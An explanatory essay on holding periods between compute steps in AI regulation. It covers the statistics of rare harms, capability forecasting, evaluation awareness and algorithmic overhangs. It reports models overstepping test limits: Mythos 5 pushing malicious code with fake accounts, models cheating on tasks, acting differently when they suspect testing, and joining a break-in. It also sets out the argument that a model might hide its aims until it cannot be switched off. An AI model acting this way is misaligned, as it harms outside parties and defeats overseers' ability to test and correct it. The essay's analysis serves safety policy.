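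The method can correct for mistakes by an AI judge if people check a random sample of its decisions. In one version, this reduced human checks to 896 on average but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. It can also handle a change in the mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how the mix has changed. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future work. They also stress that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited harm.

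Even with real traffic, detection limits are much looser than the worked example requires. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in use, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Their threshold for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour was about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 100,000 sessions would rule out a rate that high. But with 10 million sessions a day, behaviour just below the threshold could occur almost 300 times a day.

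*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes another way to forecast the worst response across 10,000 to 90,000 real queries, using the results of 100 to 1,000 test queries. The forecasts generally improved with more test queries. Even so, at one query per session, the model in the worked example would receive 90,000 queries in about 13 minutes.

For dangerous tasks with several steps, the same clean record can support very different conclusions depending on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published tests in which two early Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at every stage of a four-stage task. It calculated how many more attempts at individual stages an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. The limit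 was 169 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it kept its progress.

Both figures assume that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a stage than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. A shared hidden cause, such as a leaked password that opens every stage, would break that assumption. An agent that saves its work between sessions could also become more dangerous during a hold even if the model did not change, because it would no longer have to start again after each failure.

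### Frequent, rare and not yet possible harms

The table shows how long it would take to reach a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, still assuming 10 million sessions a day.

| Harmful events | Every event reported at once | One in ten reported, after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| One per million sessions | 7 hours | 63 days |
| One per 100 million sessions | 30 days | 360 days |
| One per 10 billion sessions | 8 years | 82 years |
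| Impossible for models at this level | Never | Never |

A hold of a few months can give good evidence about frequent harms if they appear soon after use and people report a reasonable share of them. A year can do the same for some rarer harms. For harms rarer still, a clean record sets only an upper limit on the rate, and for a catastrophe even a very low limit may be too high.

Regulators would do better to count the smaller incidents that might lead up to the most severe harms, because waiting for one of those harms to happen is not an acceptable test. If a disaster that happened once in 10 billion sessions came with a thousand near misses, there would be about one near miss a day. Even if only one in ten were reported, regulators would have a 95 per cent chance of hearing about at least one within 30 days. This works only if the near misses have the same causes as the disaster and someone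 recognises them as warnings. OpenAI's staff did not fully recognise the warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

No hold can measure the rate of a harm that current models cannot cause. If a model cannot break into a well-defended network by itself, r is zero for that harm, and the model's record will stay clean through any number of sessions. The record would be the same whether or not the next model will be able to do it.

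## Does experience at one level predict the next?

A clean record describes models that people have already used, but regulators need it for a decision about larger models that nobody has trained yet. What they learn at one compute level helps only if it carries over to the next. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* assumes that it does. The argument for learning during a hold rests on four premises:

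- Abilities change smoothly enough that results at one level give a fair forecast of the next.
- Larger models fail in the same ways as the models before them.
- Models behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them.
- A failure at the lower level would be survivable, and someone would see it.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Researchers used to argue about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei at Google described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and large ones had. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets credit only for a fully correct answer, its score stays near zero until it gets almost every part right, even if it is improving steadily. That year OpenAI also reported that it had predicted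 GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from much smaller models, some of them trained with a thousandth of the compute.

Later work suggests that averages are easier to forecast than particular abilities. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found predictable improvement in only 39 per cent of the published results it examined for individual tasks. Small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Regulators worry mostly about a few dangerous abilities, so they would often need forecasts of particular abilities, which are less reliable.

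The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the new model's contribution to the company's own AI research was in line with existing trends. OpenAI's forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were fairly close, but the company could test the finished model, which a regulator deciding whether to allow the next compute step could not do. In one series of cybersecurity tests, models went from complete failure to complete success within a few releases.

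### The Zero Energy range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its network followed many of the usual defensive practices and had no deliberately planted way in.

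| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat the range. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training compute. It does show that people could have used GPT-5.6 Sol for a year without seeing it succeed once on a network of this kind, and that the next model tested could then have succeeded every time.

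A smooth improvement can produce a jump like this. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 50 steps and that one mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 200. At 99 per cent per step it will succeed in 61 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in 95 per cent. A regulator who measured how reliably models completed each step would therefore have some warning of the jump, but would have little if they counted only completed break-ins.

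That explanation probably covers only part of what happened. AISI also saw the new models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Evaluators would not have predicted this by measuring how reliably models complete familiar steps.

The Zero Energy range could no longer measure progress the first time AISI ran it on the new models, because a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a network they could have broken into. If a comparable range takes five months to build, regulators could build two in succession during a twelve-month hold, but both might be too easy for models at the next compute level.

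### Failures that recur

Some failures have recurred in very similar forms. In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access when the model began to act against real people. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

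Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

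Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the same situation had arisen months earlier. It describes a January 2026 break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in addition to the three that Anthropic disclosed in July. A regulator who had studied the January case closely could have told evaluators to expect a capable model to misjudge what was real, and advised them to cut off internet access during tests. AISI has since stopped providing internet access by default.

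In its September assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. But the incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests with safeguards off, and the models involved were released within months of one another. They are good evidence that a neighbouring model will have the same weakness in the same setting, but weaker evidence about a model several compute steps later.

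The type of failure seen at one level carries over to the next better than its frequency does. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have reduced the problem, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested.

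### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The figure does not mean that the model behaved better in those cases, but that the test contained very little evidence of how it behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. Suppose that evaluators run 1,000 such tests and see no misconduct. By the rule of three, they could put the rate of misconduct below 0.3 per cent. But if suspicion can change the model's behaviour, only the 40 runs without suspicion show how it behaves when unsuspecting, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above 7.5 per cent, a limit 25 times higher.

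How much suspicion changes behaviour is therefore crucial, and it seems to differ from one model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, sometimes with an added line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. Still, someone who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that announcing a test made little difference would have been wrong about the next version, and the author had published a post saying roughly that four days earlier.

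Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong. So a regulator can't assume that every test result is too good and subtract a fixed amount.

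Evaluation awareness existed in earlier models, but it has grown quickly. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

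Evaluation awareness may become harder to measure from what models write. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these signs appeared in 43 per cent of audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the choices changed.

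This strengthens the case for an observation period with real users, because it provides evidence of behaviour in the setting that matters. But it doesn't fully solve the problem. During AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a simulation, and a model could make a similar mistake in ordinary use. A model could also behave well with real users only because someone might be watching.

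Good and bad behaviour also deserve different weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same belief is much weaker evidence. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of research by four frontier models. The models also differed in how readily they recognised a test without prompting. The result is reassuring about research sabotage by those four models, but it is a weak basis for approving another model.

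### Would a warning come in time?

The failures of 2026 were survivable but not always easy to see. AISI found that the July incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic missed the January case when it first searched its test records, because the search left out some tests that also had internet access. It found the case only in August, while collecting records for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and no other cases as serious turned up.

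Other failures could happen where outsiders never look. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release. A misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It notes that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

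A more basic objection is that the harm people fear most may not appear at any level until nobody can undo it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system whose aims conflict with its developers' has good reason to cooperate while they can switch it off, and to act only when they no longer can. Apollo Research (2026) connects this with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that can also deceive may appear harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards, and more capable models would probably be better at hiding this.

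A series of levels without incident can be misleading when earlier levels give no warning of danger at a later one. Suppose there is an even chance that one of five compute steps leads to an irreversible disaster, with each step equally likely to be the dangerous one.

| Steps taken safely | Chance that the next step is the dangerous one | Chance that any remaining step is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
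| 1 | 11% | 44% |
| 2 | 13% | 38% |
| 3 | 14% | 29% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |

Each safe step makes it more likely that all the steps are harmless. It also makes the next step more likely to be dangerous, because if one of the steps is dangerous, fewer remain that it could be. Longer holds would not change these probabilities, since we assume there is nothing for them to find.

Those who expect warning signs reject that assumption. Training could reach the dangerous level without any warning only if every earlier model with bad aims hid them well, including models barely able to try. The models of 2026 acted without waiting for a good opportunity. Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a stranger during an AISI exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but it had already taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so its full record gave more warning than its score on the range.

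If lesser failures usually come first, regulators can learn a great deal from their absence. Suppose that visible trouble would precede a dangerous step four times out of five, and would never precede a safe one. A level without trouble lowers the chance that the next step is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If models behave well when they suspect a test, and this reduces the chance of a warning before a dangerous step to one in five, a level without trouble lowers the chance of danger only to about 8 per cent.

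The practical difficulty for regulators is that warnings have already appeared and companies keep building larger models. Developers also train models not to repeat the failures they find. This may remove the cause or only the behaviour that revealed it, and the dispute between AISI and Anthropic over the newer models shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. A fall in incidents from one compute level to the next is therefore not enough to show that the models have become safer.

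Another reply to the objection is that researchers learn methods from current models, as well as how often those models misbehave. Anthropic can run its two-stage search on the records of its next model whatever rate of misconduct it found in this one. Researchers can also check a method by building a hidden goal into a model and asking another team to find it. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that current techniques usually pass such checks and that people can usually catch today's models when they deliberately misbehave. But Taylor suspects that this may be an easy period for oversight.

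*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated, which supports that caution. Methods probably carry over to later levels better than frequencies do, but researchers would have to check them again at every level, which they can do only once a model at that level exists.

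### Small steps and long holds

Smaller compute steps make each of these inferences more reliable. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so a 1.3-fold step equals about two months of growth, and a ninefold step equals about 16 months. After a smaller step, a model is more likely to share its predecessor's abilities and weaknesses. Smaller steps also give evaluators more data points for estimating a trend.

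At a fixed overall pace, however, smaller steps leave less time at each level. In the table, the cap is assumed to triple each year on average, and a developer trains a model for three months, tests it for one, and releases it on 1 May of Year 1. The table also shows how high the cap would be nine months after release, when a problem with that model might be found.

| Size of step | Length of hold | Public use before the next rise | Cap when the problem comes to light |
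|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 months | None | 3 times the original |
| 1.7 times | 6 months | 2 months | 3 times the original |
| 3 times | 12 months | 8 months | 3 times the original |
| 9 times | 24 months | 20 months | The original |

Small steps help most with problems that appear in tests or within days of release, because regulators can stop raising the cap before the models have changed much. They don't help with the nine-month problem, because the cap has tripled by the time anyone sees it, just as it would have with a single yearly step. The problem comes to light before the next rise only under the two-year hold, but that rise is ninefold, and what regulators have learned is least likely to carry over an increase that large.

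A small increase in compute can also produce a large increase in what a model can do. In the example of the 50-step break-in, cutting the model's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent per step raises its success rate from 36 to 61 per cent. Regulators who wanted both small increases and long holding periods would have to accept a slower pace overall. If the cap rose by 30 per cent once a year, it would take about four years to triple.

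## What changes while training compute is held still?

Even if the cap took four years to triple, the models trained under it would keep improving. Something close to a hold happened by accident after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next two and a half years, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is less than one step on the invented ladder. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

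Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. For scale, GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through the Zero Energy range, scores 162, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every completed run, scores 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

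### What a year of better methods amounts to

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. On the invented ladder, level 1 has a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and a dwell time of twelve months. With a threefold yearly gain, a developer using 10²⁷ FLOP near the end of those twelve months could match what 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the level 2 cap, would have achieved at the start. Models would therefore reach roughly level 2's expected capability before level 2 opened.

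Researchers multiply the actual FLOP by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. Newer estimates of the gain tend to be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, including post-training (further training after a model's main run), and an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

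| Yearly gain from better methods | Effective compute at the end of a 12-month hold | After the cap then triples | Time to gain a full threefold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of both ranges) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 19 months |
| 3 times (2025 estimate) | 3 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 12 months |
| 10 times (2026 best guess) | 1 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 6 months |
| 50 times (high end) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 3 months |

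To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap as methods improved. By the end of the year, the cap would need to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the 2025 estimate and 10²⁶ FLOP on Ho's. Regulators would struggle to set such a cap in advance because the plausible rates of improvement differ so much.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. The rise in capability matters more during a hold. Developers can match an existing model with little compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, but this doesn't by itself take them past the best model already built. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence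 Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls, so regulators can learn more from it about how soon smaller companies could match the approved models than about how far the leaders could go beyond them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrived at about 3.5-fold using the length of tasks that models can complete, although one of its inputs came from only two families of models.

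### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

These estimates come largely from years when companies were also training ever larger models, which a hold would prevent. That matters because some methods save more compute in larger models. Ho reports that in small experiments the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth as much compute as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

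*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of those experiments, attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from two old ideas whose benefits grow with compute, and those benefits would stop growing when the cap stopped rising. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a billionth of the cap at level 1, and left out post-training. Ho also notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A hold would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, but the years after GPT-4 suggest that progress would not come close to stopping.

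A cap might also leave researchers without enough compute to test new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original experiments. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the improvements needed almost no arithmetic, although researchers sometimes needed many chips to test them. About half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

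Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The argument applies even more strongly to a dwell time, because Barnett considered limits on all of a researcher's or company's computing, while the compute cap during a dwell time limits only a single model. One training run at level 1 would use as much compute as 25 million repetitions of the Transformer experiments. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Among methods that need a significant amount, Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. At that growth rate, the median would not reach 10²⁷ FLOP until about 2035.

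The study counts only published successes, so it misses failed experiments and much of the work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. It also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some methods may be useful only in models above a certain size. Ho thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. During a hold, developers couldn't discover which methods work only at the next level of compute, so those gains would arrive together with the extra compute.

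### Improving a model after its main training run

Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques then allowed them to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining, with post-training still at $2 million.

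Such improvements use little of the compute that a cap allows. If post-training accounts for 1 per cent of a model's training compute, tripling it raises the total by only 2 per cent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months, well within a twelve-month hold. Further increases would then quickly use up the cap, if the cap counts post-training.

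A finished model also does better with more computation for each problem, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and this is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of test had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall. After a twelve-month hold, an attacker with the same budget might therefore make ten attempts instead of one. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be almost 10 per cent.

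Developers and customers can also give a model better tools during a hold without training anything. They might add a web browser, software that coordinates many copies of the model, or a way to save progress after a failure. Saving progress made a big difference in the reanalysis of the early Gemini tests.

### When AI helps with the research

All these improvements may come faster as AI does more of the work. In Epoch AI's study of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. If better methods normally gave a threefold gain each year and now arrived twice as fast, in line with METR's November estimate for Anthropic, the yearly gain would be ninefold (3 × 3). A twelve-month hold would then allow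 two compute steps' worth of improvement.

Researchers disagree about how far this acceleration could go. Much depends on the returns to research, measured by a number r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. AI systems that did all the research could keep speeding it up if r is above 1, but the acceleration would fade if r is below 1. Ho thinks that recent fast progress suggests a higher r, but that researchers have overestimated r by crediting human effort with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than before, and puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year of automated research at about 15 per cent.

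A hold on training compute would limit the size of AI models. If researchers need ever larger training runs to keep making progress, it would also slow that progress. If they can make most of their gains by improving data and training tasks, which Ho considers possible, the hold would achieve much less.

### What builds up outside the model

Companies can also use a hold to prepare for its end, such as by expanding their compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's threefold. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies barred from training could generate data for later use, pay an outside firm to generate it, or keep records of customers' sessions to train on.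 Researchers could also keep developing methods without publishing them.

Unused chips, data and methods like these make up an overhang, which companies could apply all at once when the hold ended. How much builds up depends on what the rule forbids. Under a plain compute cap, developers can use a new method in another model of the same size as soon as they find it, so few methods go unused, but models at that compute level keep getting more capable. If regulators forbade new models altogether, capability would change less during the hold but more methods would go unused, which was one of Wang's reasons for letting training continue during a waiting period. As long as research continues, regulators can limit capability gains during the hold only by adding to the overhang, and can reduce the overhang only by allowing more of those gains.

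### The dispute over Plan A's data centres

Forethought made the most detailed version of the overhang argument in its July 2026 criticism of Plan A. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of computing power grow. Forethought calculates that if the deal failed in 2033, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would go about 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal.

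The AI Futures Project estimates that the stock of computing power will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in all, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases would make it 25 times as fast (5 × 5), so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. Under the plan, companies must also publish their new methods, including those that governments judge too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could apply all the banned methods at once.

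The figure of 25 rests on the assumptions that the fivefold rule holds over the whole increase, that the chips survive the collapse of the deal, and that nothing else limits the pace. A reader who replied to Forethought disputed the last assumption, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. If each experiment takes a week, researchers can run 52 in sequence in a year but only two in a fortnight, so the true speed-up is probably smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, suggested in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a year of progress might take about a month. Even that twelvefold speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

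The harm from a deal also depends on what would have happened without it. Forethought accepts that a faster explosion makes little difference to someone who thinks a slower one would almost certainly kill everyone. The deal would do the most harm if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the extra chips would then make one possible.

The AI Futures Project had anticipated the problem and proposed that the United States and China be able to destroy each other's new data centres. The United States might build its own in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, both countries could return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

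Forethought doubts that either country could detect a violation and respond within days, but its main doubt is whether a government would choose to respond at all. China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's new ones. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then could be most of the economy. Kokotajlo replied that the damage from responding should be high, so that governments would accept it only to stop something worse. He conceded that other countries might not act if a violator's project seemed probably safe, but thought this would still be better than the present race.

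Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let software advance slowly. If that deal failed, anyone who wanted to race would first need time to build more chips. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because allowing construction later is simpler than persuading owners to destroy what they have built. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also thinks larger models are probably a safer route to greater capability than more efficient designs, which may reason in ways that people cannot read.

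Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with that version too. He preferred his own, arguing that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that new designs are more likely than larger models to break existing safety techniques, and that plentiful compute would let developers use a safe method even if it were ten times less efficient. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant estimated that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware.

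A minimum holding period alone follows neither plan, because it limits the size of the largest training run but not the total number of chips or research on methods.

### When short holds avoid an overhang

Supporters of short, regular holds could answer that Plan A's overhang is dangerous because all limits might disappear at once. On the invented ladder, the cap only triples when a twelve-month hold ends, so a company with a hundred times as many chips as before still cannot train a model more than three times as large. Lifland and colleagues expect less unused compute to build up during a slowdown within the United States than during an international deal, because the slowdown might last a year or so and the deal would last years or decades.

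This answer works for the size of training runs if the cap rises about as fast as companies' computing power. The table assumes a company whose largest possible run equals the cap when the ladder begins. It shows how far the company's largest possible run would exceed the permitted size after three years, both under the ladder, just after the cap's third yearly rise, and under a single three-year hold at the original cap.

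| Growth in the company's computing power | With yearly threefold steps | With one three-year hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times a year | No excess | 12 times the cap |
| 3 times a year | No excess | 27 times the cap |
| 4 times a year | 2.4 times the cap | 64 times the cap |
| 5 times a year | 4.6 times the cap | 125 times the cap |

Companies also need to know the timetable well in advance and believe that governments will keep to it. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, larger computing projects take longer, so companies may have to order chips for a level two or three steps ahead. If they expect lobbying to raise the cap sooner, they will buy more chips than the timetable allows them to use in one run.

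A gate weakens the argument, because a regulator who refuses the next step turns a short hold into a longer one with no known end. If the refusals last three years, the right-hand column applies. If the agreement collapses, no next limit will contain whatever has built up.

Even a reliable timetable addresses only part of Forethought's objection. The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on all the chips that can run AI researchers and their experiments, not just on those in the largest training run. If the stock of chips grew a hundredfold in three years, it would be just as large under yearly steps as under Plan A. To address this, governments would have to limit the supply of chips or how companies use them for research.

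### What a dwell rule would have to cover

The cap would first have to count all of a model's training, including post-training, for the level people observe to stay the level regulators approved. It should probably also count the compute that larger models use to produce the model's training data. Otherwise, a company could move much of the work outside the cap.

Approval would also have to cover the tools that come with a model and the computation it may use on each task. Regulators could retest the model whenever the developer significantly changed any of these. Lifland and colleagues suggest tracking capability with something like Epoch AI's index, including for unreleased models, and keeping some tests private so they are harder to game. If a new model scored more than a set margin above the approved one, it would have to wait for the next step. The margin would have to be small, since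 only four points separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra. Urgent repairs would need a faster route. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and waiting for a full retest would have prolonged the problem.

Other provisions would limit what companies could save up. Lifland and colleagues proposed, for a related rule, that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Regulators could also slow research itself by adding a waiting period for models that assist with it, or by limiting the share of computing power it uses. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggested that companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

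The stricter these rules are, the more unused methods will have accumulated when the hold ends. If methods improve threefold during a year in which no one may use them, and the cap then triples, effective compute rises ninefold at once. To limit the rise to threefold, regulators would have to let developers use the new methods but leave the cap unchanged.

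## Is it better to wait or to learn by using?

Every month of a hold delays the benefits of the next AI models as well as their dangers. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn during it. Four formal models of this trade-off give different answers, largely because their assumptions about how people learn differ. All four are about when to adopt or release an AI system, so they apply to compute steps only indirectly.

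### When knowledge comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, it harms every sector that uses it, in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

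Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and λ the rate at which it would then arrive. Each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic, so μ falls, at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck),

where η is the chance that the sector could not switch back after a disaster. Sectors with the least to lose switch first, and others follow as μ falls. Adoption is therefore gradual, and usually speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

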